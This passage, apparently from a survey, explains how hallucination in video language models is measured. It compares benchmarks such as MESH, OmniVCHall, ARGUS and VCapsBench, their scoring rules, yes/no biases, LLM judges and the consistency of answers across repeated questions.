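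Some models failed even this test because they were biased toward answering yes. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B said yes 86.3 percent of the time and got 63.0 percent right. Since 51.2 percent of the correct answers were "yes", it must have accepted about 98 percent of the objects that were present and rejected only 26 percent of those that were absent. It scored 81.4 percent on the four-option version, so it could evidently tell many of the objects apart but said yes to both when asked about them separately. Other models leaned toward no. Qwen2-VL-72B, for example, said yes only 31.4 percent of the time.

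The questions about people use eight features: gender, type of garment, its colour, its shade, sleeves, collar, pockets, and whether the person wears glasses. Coarse questions mention only gender, garment and colour, as in "a woman wearing a green T-shirt". Fine questions mention all eight. Their traps copy the garment and colour of someone in the clip, so the model has to detect a smaller difference, such as a missing collar. The table gives accuracy on short clips of eight frames. All five models date from 2023 or 2024.

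| Model | Yes or no, coarse | Yes or no, fine | Four options, coarse | Four options, fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0 percent | 81.8 percent | 84.7 percent | 59.7 percent |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91.9 percent | 82.3 percent | 83.8 percent | 69.0 percent |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.4 percent | 79.8 percent | 94.9 percent | 75.5 percent |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 93.4 percent | 81.4 percent | 95.4 percent | 78.1 percent |
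| Video-LLaVA-7B | 53.2 percent | 50.0 percent | 33.7 percent | 25.3 percent |

Video-LLaVA-7B was barely better than guessing on the coarse questions and no better on the fine ones. The other four models handled coarse questions well, but scored 9 to 15 points lower on fine yes-or-no questions and 14 to 25 points lower on fine four-option ones. The high coarse scores don't quite show that models identify colours reliably, because a coarse trap can differ in several features at once. A model can reject "a man in a red jacket" because there is no man, without checking the jacket.

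Models answered less accurately when they were given more frames. GPT-4o's score on fine-grained four-option questions fell from 59.7 to 50.9 percent when the clips grew from 8 frames to 64. In a smaller experiment, Yang and colleagues gave six models either a single frame in which the person was prominent or four frames spread across the video. All six did worse with four, and Qwen2-VL-7B dropped from 82.3 to 67.7 percent. The detail was visible in the single frame, so poor sampling can't explain the errors that the extra frames caused. Yang and colleagues think irrelevant frames act as noise. They blame the weak fine-grained scores overall on the pooling of visual tokens and the use of training captions that seldom go beyond gender or clothing colour, though accuracy figures alone aren't enough to tell these causes apart.

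Models also had trouble connecting a person's appearance with an action. To test this, Yang and colleagues joined four or five short activity clips into one video and wrote three kinds of false statements about it. LLaVA-Video-7B scored 95.5 percent when the statement included an action from another video, 76.6 percent when it included a person from another video, and 60.6 percent when it swapped the actions of two people who were both in the video.

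### OmniVCHall and combined details

The invented description is wrong about the drink, the coat and the place at once. *Learning to Decode Against Compositional Hallucination in Video Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xing, Zha and colleagues, 2026) introduces OmniVCHall, a test that focuses on questions involving several details together. It has 9,027 questions about 823 clips, mostly two to ten seconds long. About half the clips are real footage and the rest are AI-generated. The test covers eight types of error, including objects (a cat for a dog), attributes (a blue ball for a red one) and scenes (a school for a hospital).

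Xing and colleagues tested 39 models and ran the closed ones in January 2026. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest at 77 percent, followed by GPT-5.2 and the largest Qwen3-VL at 76. GPT-4o scored 71, and three human volunteers averaged 95. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, so the gap between models and people may now be smaller. Error rates were highest on camera movement, where a model may mistake a zoom for an object moving closer.

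Combining several details in one question generally lowered scores. On real footage, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 78 percent of yes-or-no questions about one detail and 71 percent of those about several. On multiple-choice questions, its score fell from 79 to 74 percent. Human scores fell by three points on yes-or-no questions and did not fall on multiple-choice questions.

Splitting the yes-or-no results by the correct answer reveals something that the averages hide:

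| Model, on real footage | True, one detail | False, one detail | True, several details | False, several details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68 percent | 84 percent | 53 percent | 84 percent |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 percent | 77 percent | 57 percent | 81 percent |
| VideoChat-Flash-7B | 94 percent | 40 percent | 90 percent | 36 percent |

VideoChat-Flash-7B, a small open model, has the familiar bias towards answering "yes". The two leading models err towards "no", and Gemini 3 Pro rejected almost half of the true statements that combined several details. Errors on individual details could explain this without a general habit of answering "no". To accept "a woman in a green jacket is drinking tea in a hotel lobby", a model must get three details right. If it reads each one correctly 80 percent of the time, independently, it will get all three right only 51 percent of the time. It can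 reject a false version after finding just one mismatch, real or imagined. The result matters for automatic checking because a checker that rejects true statements would raise many false alarms. Chen and colleagues examine automatic checking with their own test, VidHalLoc.

One weakness of multiple-choice questions is that a model can choose the least bad option without being sure of it. Xing and colleagues added options such as "All others are correct" and "All others are wrong" to about 27 percent of their multiple-choice questions. One question asks what two trays contain. The altered version replaces the right answer, that one tray contains white powder and the other contains nothing, with "All others are wrong", so the model has to recognize that each remaining description is wrong.

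Suppose the options for the invented clip were coffee, cola and tea. A model that rated tea slightly more likely than the others would pick it and get full credit. If "All others are wrong" replaced tea, the same model would have to be confident enough to reject coffee outright. Xing and colleagues report that such options reduced accuracy significantly. They think the drop shows unstable judgement, but some of it may come from the extra logical step. The human volunteers did well on the test as a whole, so the questions are at least answerable.

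**Changing how the model picks its answer.** Xing and colleagues also developed a method, TriCD, that leaves the model's own weights alone. It computes scores for the next word in three ways: from the original video (q₀), from a version that emphasises prominent or moving areas (q₊), and from a deliberately damaged version (q₋). The damage may be blur, noise, removal of colour, mirroring, or missing or reordered frames. The final score for each candidate word is

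q = q₀ + 0.8(q₊ − q₀) + 0.4(q₀ − q₋).

Suppose the question is "Is she drinking coffee?" and the original scores are 2.2 for "yes" and 2.0 for "no", so the model would wrongly say yes. In the damaged video, "yes" hardly changes, at 2.1, but "no" falls to 0.8. This suggests that "no" depended on the picture and "yes" did not. If the emphasised video gives 2.2 for "yes" and 2.4 for "no", the final scores are 2.24 and 2.80, and the answer changes to "no". (These scores are invented.)

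TriCD raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 67 to 73 percent and VideoLLaMA3-7B's from 60 to 67, gains of six and seven percentage points. The headline gain of "over 10%" is relative. When the damage was chosen at random, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 63 percent, lower than without the method. The components that select the damage and the emphasis were trained on other OmniVCHall questions, so part of the improvement may come from training on this style of test. TriCD also increased the time per question from 3.9 to 9.1 seconds. A related method by Cai and colleagues, which needs no training, raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on VideoHallucer only from 52.0 to 53.3 percent.

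### Why the headline scores differ so much

*VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a broad assessment of the trustworthiness of video models, includes 1,218 multiple-choice questions about hallucination. Of the 19 models tested, the best, InternVL2.5-78B, scored around 65 percent, and many scored near 50. Within a family of models, larger versions nearly always did better.

| Test | Best score | Model | Unit that earns credit |
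|---|---|---|---|
| VideoHallucer | 37.8 percent | Gemini 1.5 (2024) | A pair of questions |
| VMDT, hallucination part | About 65 percent | InternVL2.5-78B (2024) | One question |
| OmniVCHall | 77 percent | Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | One question |
| VidHalluc | 81.2 percent | GPT-4o (2024) | Mainly one question |
| MESH | 85.6 percent | InternVL2.5-78B (2024) | One question |
| EventHallusion | 91.9 percent | GPT-4o (2024) | Mainly one question |

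The VideoHallucer figure is the best that Huang and colleagues list, but several small open models have since passed it. Differences between models explain only part of the spread in scores, since the same model, GPT-4o, scored 71 percent on OmniVCHall, 79 on MESH, 81 on VidHalluc and 92 on EventHallusion.

The scoring rule accounts for much of VideoHallucer's low position. A model that answered each question correctly 61 or 62 percent of the time, independently, would get both questions right in 37.8 percent of pairs. Scoring the other tests by pairs would lower their scores too. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 78 percent of OmniVCHall's simplest yes-or-no questions on real footage, accepting 68 percent of true statements and rejecting 84 percent of false ones. If those statements came in matched pairs and the answers were independent, the model would get both right in 57 percent of pairs.

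A bias toward answering yes widens the gap between scores on single questions and scores on pairs. EVA would average 67 percent on VideoHallucer's single questions if the correct answer were yes for half of them and no for the other half, but it got only 39 percent of the pairs right. Its single-question average would rise with the share of questions whose correct answer is yes.

The wording of a question also affects how well models answer it. Some VMDT questions include deceptive context, and average accuracy on these across all the models was 32.7 percent. Potter and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer questions based on false premises when they should refuse. They also used other models to help choose the questions, including naturally difficult ones, so their results describe hard cases rather than typical videos.

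The kind of detail tested can affect scores as much as the model, question format or clip length. In MESH, GPT-4o scored 25 points lower on questions about fine features of a person's appearance than on questions about coarse ones, with the same format and clip length. A test's average can therefore be high or low because of its mix of questions.

### Recognising a detail and writing it

A question such as "Is the woman drinking coffee?" supplies a candidate word and indicates where to look. In a description, the model has to find the word itself, and its own previous sentence may have made "coffee" more likely. If she is drinking tea, a model could recognise this when asked and still write "coffee" in a description. A model might also correctly write "a hot drink" but answer yes to the coffee question because of yes-bias. Rawal and colleagues, who in 2025 released ARGUS, a test of free descriptions,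 report that models make far more errors in free text than on multiple-choice questions.

Yang and colleagues defend the use of questions by citing research on image models, which found that scores based on captions are unstable, favour short captions, and depend on hand-written rules that miss or misclassify statements. A question also makes a model give an answer about a detail that it would leave out of a cautious caption. They prefer multiple-choice questions to yes-or-no ones because some details are debatable. If a shirt is mostly pink with some grey and black threads, "Is the shirt pink?" has no definite answer, but pink may clearly be the best of four options.

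They also report that models that fail MESH questions often write wrong or ambiguous descriptions of the videos. This is a more direct but partial reply to the objection. It suggests that a failed question is a warning sign, but it doesn't show how often a model answers a question correctly and then writes the wrong word in its description.

A model may answer correctly without having seen the detail. When Gong and colleagues compared three systems' answers with the evidence in long videos, they found that 42 to 65 percent of the correct answers could lack support from the video. They also ran five systems on both VideoHallucer, which asks yes-or-no questions, and ARGUS, which scores written descriptions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did best on both, but EVA came last on VideoHallucer's question pairs and had the second-best hallucination score on ARGUS. Five systems and two different sets of videos are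 too few to establish the cause, but a bias toward answering yes would produce this pattern, because it makes a system fail the false question in each pair, while writing a description involves no yes-or-no questions.

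## Tests that check free descriptions claim by claim

A free description has no answer key, so evaluators usually split it into claims and compare each claim with the video or with a reference description written by a person. The hallucination rate is the share of claims that the video or reference doesn't support. The omission rate is the share of facts in the reference that the description leaves out.

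Suppose a model writes this about the invented clip: "A woman in a blue jacket sits in a hotel lobby and drinks coffee from a paper cup. A reception desk is behind her." The reference lists ten facts.

| Reference fact | Claim in the description | Result |
|---|---|---|
| There is a woman | The same | Correct |
| She wears a jacket | The same | Correct |
| The jacket is green | The jacket is blue | Wrong |
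| She is sitting | The same | Correct |
| She is in a hotel lobby | The same | Correct |
| She drinks tea | She drinks coffee | Wrong |
| The cup is paper | The same | Correct |
| A reception desk is behind her | The same | Correct |
| A tea tag hangs over the rim | None | Omitted |
| The camera stays still | None | Omitted |

Two of the eight claims are wrong, so the hallucination rate is 25 percent. Four of the ten reference facts do not appear in the description, so the omission rate is 40 percent. The omission rate would be 20 percent under the rule in *MotionAtlas*, which does not also count a wrong detail as an omission.

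If the model had written only "A woman sits in a hotel lobby", all three of its claims would be correct. The hallucination rate would fall to zero, but the omission rate would rise to 70 percent.

The error rate also depends on how an evaluator splits the text into claims. If "drinks coffee" becomes two claims, that she is drinking and that the drink is coffee, the first description has two errors in nine claims, or 22 percent. Error rates from tests with different splitting rules are therefore not directly comparable.

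### Early methods for images and video

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR in 2018 to find invented objects in image captions. It compares the objects a caption names with those known to be in the picture. Liu and Wan (2023) point out in *Models See Hallucinations* that CHAIR covers only 80 kinds of object and one type of error. It could catch an invented suitcase but not a jacket of the wrong colour.

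Liu and Wan had three graduate students check 6,552 sentences that captioning models had written about 300 videos of everyday activities and cooking. The students found factual errors in 57.0 percent of the sentences but only 15.2 percent of the words. In the everyday videos, 38.3 percent of the errors concerned actions, 25.6 percent people, 19.6 percent objects, and 6.6 percent adjectives, including colours and numbers. In the cooking videos, 92.7 percent concerned objects, such as ingredients. These models are much older than today's and wrote short, plain captions, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

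Liu and Wan also developed an automatic score, FactVC. They took an existing model that measures how well text matches images and trained it further on true captions and copies with deliberate errors. For captions of the everyday videos, FactVC's scores had a correlation of up to 0.55 with the students' ratings, compared with 0.18 for BLEU-4, an older measure that counts the word sequences a caption shares with a reference. But FactVC only gives a caption a similarity score and does not list which claims are wrong.

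### ARGUS

*ARGUS*, which Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, measures both errors and omissions. The test uses 500 videos averaging 26 seconds, each with a detailed human description averaging 477 words.

An LLM judge, GPT-4o, is given the human description and the model's description, but not the video. It classifies each of the model's sentences as summary, visual description or action. It also labels each sentence as supported by the human description, contradicted by it or undetermined, and notes which line provides the support. A sentence gets a penalty of 0 if it is supported and 1 if the human description contradicts it or just doesn't mention it.

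Each pair of supported sentences about actions that is in the wrong order also adds 0.1 to the cost. For example, a model would get this penalty if it wrote that the woman puts her cup down and then drinks, when she drinks first. The judge might match an invented event to a similar event much later in the reference, which would make many correct sentences look out of order. The scoring program therefore searches for the matching with the lowest total cost, and can count a badly misplaced sentence as a content error instead.

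To compare descriptions of different lengths, Rawal and colleagues divide the total cost C by the highest cost the description could have had:

hallucination cost = 100 × C / (n − d + 0.1 × d(d − 1)/2),

where n is the number of sentences and d the number of supported action sentences. Suppose a description has ten sentences, of which three are unsupported, four describe actions correctly and in order, and three are correct in other ways. The total cost is 3 and the maximum is 6.6, which gives a score of 45 percent, even though only 30 percent of the sentences are unsupported. At ordinary lengths, the score is therefore higher than the share of bad sentences whenever a description contains correctly ordered actions and some errors.

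The omission cost reverses the comparison, so the judge checks each sentence of the human description against the model's. Rawal and colleagues tested 23 models, generally with 16 frames per video. The hallucination costs of some of them were:

| Model | Hallucination cost |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41 percent |
| GPT-4o | About 44 percent |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, with preference training | 45 percent |
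| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 48 percent |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 58 percent |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 59 percent |
| InternVL2-4B | 80 percent |

All of these models have successors. In September 2026, Gong and colleagues reported hallucination costs of 51 to 66 percent and omission costs of 82 to 84 percent for five small open systems.

Errors about actions fell faster than errors in visual descriptions from the weakest models to the strongest. Rawal and colleagues conclude that strong models are more reliable at describing events than at avoiding invented visual details. More frames did not always reduce errors. In a test on 50 videos, Gemini 2.0 Flash made fewer errors with 64 frames than with two, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved at first as frames were added, then got worse at 64.

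Rawal and colleagues claim that models make more errors in free text than on multiple-choice questions. In their example, LLaVA-OneVision-7B correctly answers that a clip contains one chameleon but then describes two. They also found that models can answer some test questions correctly by guessing from general knowledge. GPT-4o, given no video, answered both questions correctly in 32.5 percent of a set of VideoHallucer pairs, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The size of the gap between questions and free text is harder to establish, because an ARGUS cost and a percentage of correct answers are different measures and usually cover different details.

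### VCapsBench

One way around this problem is to answer the same questions from a video and from its description. *VCapsBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides 109,796 yes-or-no questions for this purpose, about 5,677 videos, most of them 4 to 16 seconds long. The questions cover 21 dimensions, such as colour, action and camera movement. AI models drafted the questions and answers, and people corrected them.

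The model under test first writes a description. A language model then reads the description, without the video, and answers each question with "yes", "no" or "unanswerable". If P answers match the reference answer, N answers conflict with it and U are unanswerable, the three scores are:

- accuracy = P / (P + N + U)
- inconsistency rate = N / (P + N)
- coverage = (P + N) / (P + N + U)

Suppose the ten reference facts about the invented clip become ten questions. Answers based on the description with the blue jacket and the coffee would match the reference on six questions and conflict with it on two. The other two questions couldn't be answered from the description. Its accuracy would be 60 percent (6 of 10), its coverage 80 percent (8 of 10), and its inconsistency rate 25 percent (2 of the 8 answerable questions).

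The inconsistency rate is the error rate on the questions that the description answers. Despite its name, it does not measure whether a model changes its answer from one run to the next. Zhang and colleagues calculated it with two judges. The first figure in each table cell comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro and the second from GPT-4.1.

| Model that wrote the description | Colour | Object ("entity") | Background | All 21 dimensions |
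|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.2 / 12.2 percent | 7.5 / 5.9 percent | 9.8 / 5.1 percent | 14.6 / 10.3 percent |
| GPT-4o | 18.5 / 13.2 percent | 8.0 / 6.5 percent | 10.7 / 6.2 percent | 15.9 / 10.2 percent |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 18.8 / 15.2 percent | 9.6 / 9.0 percent | 12.4 / 8.0 percent | 16.0 / 11.0 percent |

The published tables appear to swap the columns for objects and object sizes for these models, so the figures here follow the paper's text. The test has no separate dimension for clothing, and "background" is the closest to a score for scenes. With either judge, all three models made errors about colour more often than about which objects were present. This fits the suspicion that wrong colours are more common than published complaints suggest.

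The test is weak at detecting added details because most of its reference answers are "yes", so the questions mainly concern things that are in the video. If a description put a suitcase beside the woman, the score would get worse only if one of the roughly 19 questions about the clip asked about luggage. A model can also get a low inconsistency rate by saying little. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the small Qwen2-VL-7B had the lowest overall inconsistency rate of all ten models, 9.7 percent, but its descriptions covered only 53 percent of the questions, compared with 86 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

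In *OACap*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the same questions. Descriptions from four Qwen models and Kimi-K2.6 had inconsistency rates of 19.8 to 22.5 percent. These rates are higher than the 2025 figures, but the judge and the instructions were different, so the increase doesn't show that models have become worse.

In their results, Qwen3.8-27B answered 72.9 percent of the questions correctly when it watched the video and 69.2 percent when it read only its own description. The description left 11.8 percent of the questions open, and 78.5 percent of the answers to the rest were right. The description scored lower in this test because it left things out, and there is no sign that writing freely made the model much less accurate. The comparison slightly favors the description, because a model can choose to mention the details it sees most clearly.

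### VidHal and the ranking of captions

*VIDHAL* (Choong, Guo and Kankanhalli, 2024) tests whether models can tell small errors from large ones. It gives a model a video and three captions: a true one, one with a mild hallucination and one with a more serious hallucination. The model must pick the best caption and, in a separate task, rank all three. GPT-4o wrote the captions for all 1,000 videos.

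The ranking score is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for the exact reverse, and it gives most weight to the top of the list. For the invented clip, the correct order of captions might be that the woman drinks tea, drinks coffee and eats soup. A model that swaps tea and coffee scores 0.63, while one that swaps coffee and soup scores 0.87.

| Model | Picks the true caption | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
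| GPT-4o | 77.2 percent | 0.84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67.1 percent | 0.77 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B | 66.3 percent | 0.64 |
| VideoLLaMA2-72B | 64.7 percent | 0.79 |
| Random choice | 32.6 percent | 0.51 |

The stronger models could usually choose the true caption over the serious hallucination. Most models had more trouble telling the true caption from the mild hallucination, which might say "coffee" instead of "tea". VidHal does not score descriptions that models write themselves, but a model that can't rank "tea" above "coffee" when given both captions is unlikely to choose reliably between them in its own description.

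### Human corrections of captions from 2026

The most informative recent test has people check the descriptions instead of comparing them with a fixed reference. In *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures*, Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) had six models describe 196 clips with a median length of ten seconds. Each model wrote an overview and a section-by-section timeline of each clip. In August 2026, trained annotators watched the clips, corrected every material error in the descriptions and recorded its type.

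| Model | Overviews accepted as written | Timelines with a factual error | Timelines with an important omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 72.7 percent | 24.9 percent | 16.6 percent |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 72.1 percent | 36.4 percent | 14.4 percent |
| Kimi K3 | 71.5 percent | 33.5 percent | 13.9 percent |
| Seed 2.1 Turbo | 69.8 percent | 32.1 percent | 19.5 percent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7 percent | 30.3 percent | 23.9 percent |
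| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.1 percent | 46.4 percent | 19.3 percent |

A factual error means a wrong person, object, action, attribute, number or position, so both the coffee and the blue jacket would count. The percentages are shares of whole timelines, which had a median length of 224 words. A timeline with a single mistake counts as having an error. The share of wrong claims must be much lower, but Khedia and colleagues did not count individual claims. The four leading models are too close in accepted overviews to rank.

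In one clip, a person wipes a tiled wall with a cloth in one hand and holds a bottle in the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro described the hands as belonging to two people. This mistake led it to also describe the two people squeezing and twisting the cloth together, which never happened.

In 35.1 percent of cases where annotators accepted an overview, the same annotator rejected at least one section of the accompanying timeline. Khedia and colleagues think that a closer reading reveals more errors, but the timeline is also a separate text with more than twice as many words, so there is more room for error.

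### The trade-off between errors and omissions

In the invented example, the shorter description had fewer errors but more omissions. The evidence doesn't show the same trade-off across models. In ARGUS, models that scored worse on hallucination also tended to score worse on omission (a correlation of 0.65). Khedia and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two rates in their timelines (−0.02). A model that picks up more of the video can both mention more and get more of it right.

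The trade-off does appear when developers change a given model. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which presents a method for training caption models, reports that training with a single overall reward can cut hallucinations sharply but often increases the number of missing facts. Preference training may have had a similar effect on LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B. It was among the best open models in ARGUS at avoiding hallucination, but its omission cost was 85 percent, which Rawal and colleagues interpret as caution.

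Discarding visual tokens can also shift the balance between hallucination and omission. *Sink-Token-Aware Pruning for Fine-Grained Video Understanding in Efficient Video LLMs* (2026) reports ARGUS results for a model that kept only 10 percent of its visual tokens. With the FastVid method, its hallucination cost fell from 55.1 to 51.5 percent and its omission cost rose from 73.3 to 79.0 percent. With VisionZip, both costs rose, so removing visual information doesn't necessarily reduce hallucination.

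Analyzing only rejected sections of the timeline can make errors and omissions seem to trade off when they don't. Khedia and colleagues' annotators recorded the type of fault only when they rejected a section. Among rejected sections, the correlation between errors and omissions is −0.52, but across all 4,672 sections it is −0.01. The correlations differ because every rejected section must have some fault, so one with no omission is more likely to have an error.

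Some tests combine errors and omissions in a single score. FSCap-Bench, which Shi and colleagues built from 498 videos, divides the reference facts into central ("core") facts and supporting ones. Its score is

0.8 × 2PR / (P + R) + 0.2 × S,

where P is the share of claims with support, R the weighted share of core facts that the description contains, and S the share of supporting facts. Suppose the core facts of the invented clip are the woman, her sitting, the lobby and the tea, all with equal weight. The longer description, with its two errors, scores 0.70. "A woman sits in a hotel lobby" scores 0.69. The near tie depends heavily on the choice of core facts and weights, and a single number hides how different the two descriptions are.

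### Incomplete references

Even a long human description leaves out things that the video shows. Suppose the lobby also has a rug and a lamp, which the ten-fact reference does not mention. If a model adds both to its first description, it makes ten claims, of which two are wrong. A strict comparison with the reference would also count the two correct additions as unsupported, for a total of four, and report a hallucination rate of 40 percent instead of 20.

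ARGUS has this weakness because it penalizes a sentence that the reference neither confirms nor contradicts as heavily as a false one. Similarly, when measuring precision, *OmniCapBench* (2026) tells its judge to mark a fact "not covered" whether the reference omits it or contradicts it, though it also tells the judge not to assess hallucination separately. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their test can also make a correct claim look unsupported if the reference omits it.

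One remedy is to check the extra claims against the video. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a training method that gives limited credit for true details outside the reference and none for unsupported ones. In a cartoon clip, for example, Qwen3-VL-30B mistook the impact lines around a sack for spraying water. That claim deserves no credit even if the reference doesn't mention water. This approach needs a judge that can interpret the video accurately, which is the ability being tested.

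### Errors by judges and disagreement between people

The published agreement figures measure different things. Krippendorff's alpha and Cohen's kappa correct for chance agreement, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| What was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Liu and Wan: three people, on whether a sentence contains an error | Alpha 0.65 (everyday videos), 0.77 (cooking) |
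| Liu and Wan: the same people, on which words are wrong | Alpha 0.56 (everyday videos), 0.69 (cooking) |
| Rawal and colleagues: people and the ARGUS judging method | 91.3 percent |
| Choong and colleagues: people and the intended order of VidHal captions | 87 percent |
| Khedia and colleagues: two AI judges, on whether an annotator missed a defect | Kappa 0.25 |

The 91.3 percent agreement for ARGUS is encouraging, but most of the disagreements concerned fine visual details, so agreement on colours or drinks may be lower than the average. Rawal and colleagues also repeated part of the test with four other judges, whose rankings of the models had correlations of at least 0.92 with GPT-4o's. This supports the order of the models more than their scores, since a strict judge and a lenient one can produce the same ranking.

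In VCapsBench, GPT-4o's descriptions had an inconsistency rate of 15.9 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, but 10.2 percent when GPT-4.1 judged the same descriptions. People who checked a sample of 100 found a rate of 13.3 percent. Zhang and colleagues consider the automatic and manual results generally consistent, but they compare the sample with averages over the full test, which doesn't show whether people and the judge models agreed on individual answers.

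Shi and colleagues tested scoring methods by adding invented content to about 300 clean captions, which should lower the scores. Their own score fell in 98.3 percent of cases. The average score from a version of ARGUS with a Qwen judge rose slightly, from 0.503 to 0.512. The original ARGUS uses a different judge, so this result is a reason to retest a scoring method after adapting it.

Judging from the video is harder than comparing two texts. Khedia and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro watch the clips and list the defects in each caption. When a rejected caption was compared with an accepted one, both picked at random, the judge had counted more defects in the rejected one about 56 percent of the time, with ties counted as half. Chance would give 50 percent. This poor result may be partly because the judge counted defects in both the overview and the timeline, while the human verdict covered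 only the overview. The judge also found fewer defects in Gemini's captions (1.2 on average) than in those of the other models (1.6 to 2.5). This looks like bias towards its own kind of output, because annotators had rejected Gemini's overviews more often than those of most other models.

Human verdicts are also uncertain. Liu and Wan's annotators agreed least about which individual words were wrong, and details like "coffee" and "blue" depend on individual words. In Khedia and colleagues' test, only one annotator corrected each caption. A reviewer changed few of the verdicts but had already seen the annotator's decisions, so this doesn't measure independent agreement. After allowing for chance, Khedia and colleagues estimate that rejection rates varied about as much between annotators (a standard deviation of 7.3 percentage points) as between models (7.1 points).

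## Asking about the same clip again or in other words

If a model describes a woman as drinking coffee and later describes her as drinking tea in the same clip, the video can't have caused the change. The software may have picked a different word at random, or the company may have updated the model without announcing it. The user may have reworded the request or asked for more detail, or earlier turns in the conversation may have influenced the answer. A user can't tell which of these happened from the changed answer alone, so an experiment has to vary one of them and keep the others fixed.

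| Possible cause | What to vary | What to keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of words | Nothing: repeat the same request many times | Model version, settings and wording, with a new conversation each time |
| Rewording | The wording, but not the meaning | Model version, with random choice switched off and a new conversation each time |
| Request for more detail | How much detail the user asks for | The same as for rewording |
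| Earlier turns | Whether the question comes first or follows others | Model version and wording, with random choice switched off |
| Model update | The model version | Wording and settings, with a new conversation each time |

Researchers can save a copy of an open model, which lets them rule out an update as the cause of a changed answer. With a commercial service, they may only be able to repeat a fixed set of questions over several weeks and look for a day when many answers change at once. The frames also have to stay the same, which they did not when the leaf blower became a rake in the description.

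### Measuring agreement

Suppose five differently worded questions about the drink in the invented clip yield coffee, coffee, coffee, tea and beer. Five answers make ten pairs, and the only pairs that agree are the three that match coffee with coffee, so the agreement is 30 percent. Only "tea" is right, so the accuracy is 20 percent. In general, if there are n answers and answer k occurs cₖ times,

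agreement = Σ cₖ(cₖ − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

which here is (3 × 2) / (5 × 4) = 0.3.

Agreement between answers doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy, because a model can answer "coffee" all five times and be wrong every time. Disagreement does set an upper limit on accuracy. Since the cup holds only one drink, at most three of the first five answers can be right.

Some studies compare marks instead of answers. Jing, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints*, count two answers as consistent if both are right or both are wrong. This makes sense for yes-or-no questions, but for the drink it would count "coffee" and "beer" as consistent. The choice of measure makes a large difference:

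| Measure | Coffee, coffee, coffee, tea, beer | Coffee five times |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with the same answer | 30 percent | 100 percent |
| Pairs with the same mark, right or wrong | 60 percent | 100 percent |
| Answers that are right | 20 percent | 0 percent |
| At least one answer is right | Yes | No |
| The most common answer is right | No | No |

### Repeating the same request

Random choice is easy to switch off by having the model always pick the most probable word, which is called "greedy decoding". Repeated runs are then nearly identical, though in theory they should match exactly. Pipal, Vogel and Wack (2026), in *What Does the Model See?*, used open models to code German-language news videos from TikTok for nine features, such as whether a journalist is visible and whether there is music. They ran 50 videos a second time with identical settings and greedy decoding. Depending on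 the setup, 97.3 to 99.8 percent of the codes stayed the same, and all nine codes matched for 81 to 98 percent of the videos. The changes may come from tiny rounding differences in the computation, which can matter when two answers are almost equally probable.

The codes were much more repeatable than accurate. When the six models received the videos directly, they scored between 0.70 and 0.77 against human coders on seven of the features, where 1 is a perfect score. A second run would therefore repeat most of the mistakes. The models also had to choose from a short list of codes, which leaves less room for variation than a free description.

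*Video-Bench* (2025) reports less stable results from a model that rates the image quality of AI-generated videos. In three identical runs with random choice switched off, only 67 percent of the videos got the same rating every time. The differences were mostly small, as shown by a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement) of 0.867.

An early, informal test in the GDELT Project's *LMMs & Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro Watching Television News* suggests how much open-ended descriptions of the same clip could vary. The testers gave the model a six-minute clip of Russian television news from March 2024 and asked it six times, each time in a new session, to "describe this video in detail". Only the fifth answer gave a reasonably full list of the stories. The others covered only a few, and one of them missed almost all.

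Most of the differences between these answers are omissions, which don't conflict, but the answers also disagree about the ending. In three of them, the video ends with Vladimir Putin's holiday greeting to women. In another it ends with the anchorman thanking viewers, in another with reports on holiday celebrations, and in the most detailed answer with mimes giving flowers to women. The celebrations and the mimes may be the same footage, but the answers can't all be right about how the clip ends.

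The GDELT Project had tried the same request on the same clip the day before and received more detailed answers, some with invented content. One described a segment on the arrival of spring, another added a fire at a factory, and another said the video had English subtitles. The fullest answer from the next day lists footage of a factory and then footage of a fire, so the model may have merged two real shots into the factory fire. When asked for a transcript, the model wrote one, although this version of Gemini received no sound.

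The testers suggested that Google might have updated the model overnight, or that the first day's runs had been lucky. Another possible explanation is that the first day's requests were all part of one conversation, with the earlier answers still in the model's input. That would explain why each new answer repeated the previous one almost word for word and then added to it. The next day's runs began from scratch, so the comparison is weak evidence of an update.

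### Rewording the question

The most detailed controlled study on video is *On the Consistency of Video Large Language Models in Temporal Comprehension* (2024). Jung, Xiao and colleagues asked ten models when a described event happens, then repeated the question with three rewordings of the description. The rewordings replaced words, changed active sentences to passive ones or rearranged the sentence.

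Two answers counted as the same if the time they shared was at least half of the total time they covered. If one answer has the woman drinking from second 2 to second 6 and the other from second 3 to second 7, they share three of the five seconds, or 60 percent, so they match. Jung and colleagues calculated consistency only for events that the model had located correctly the first time.

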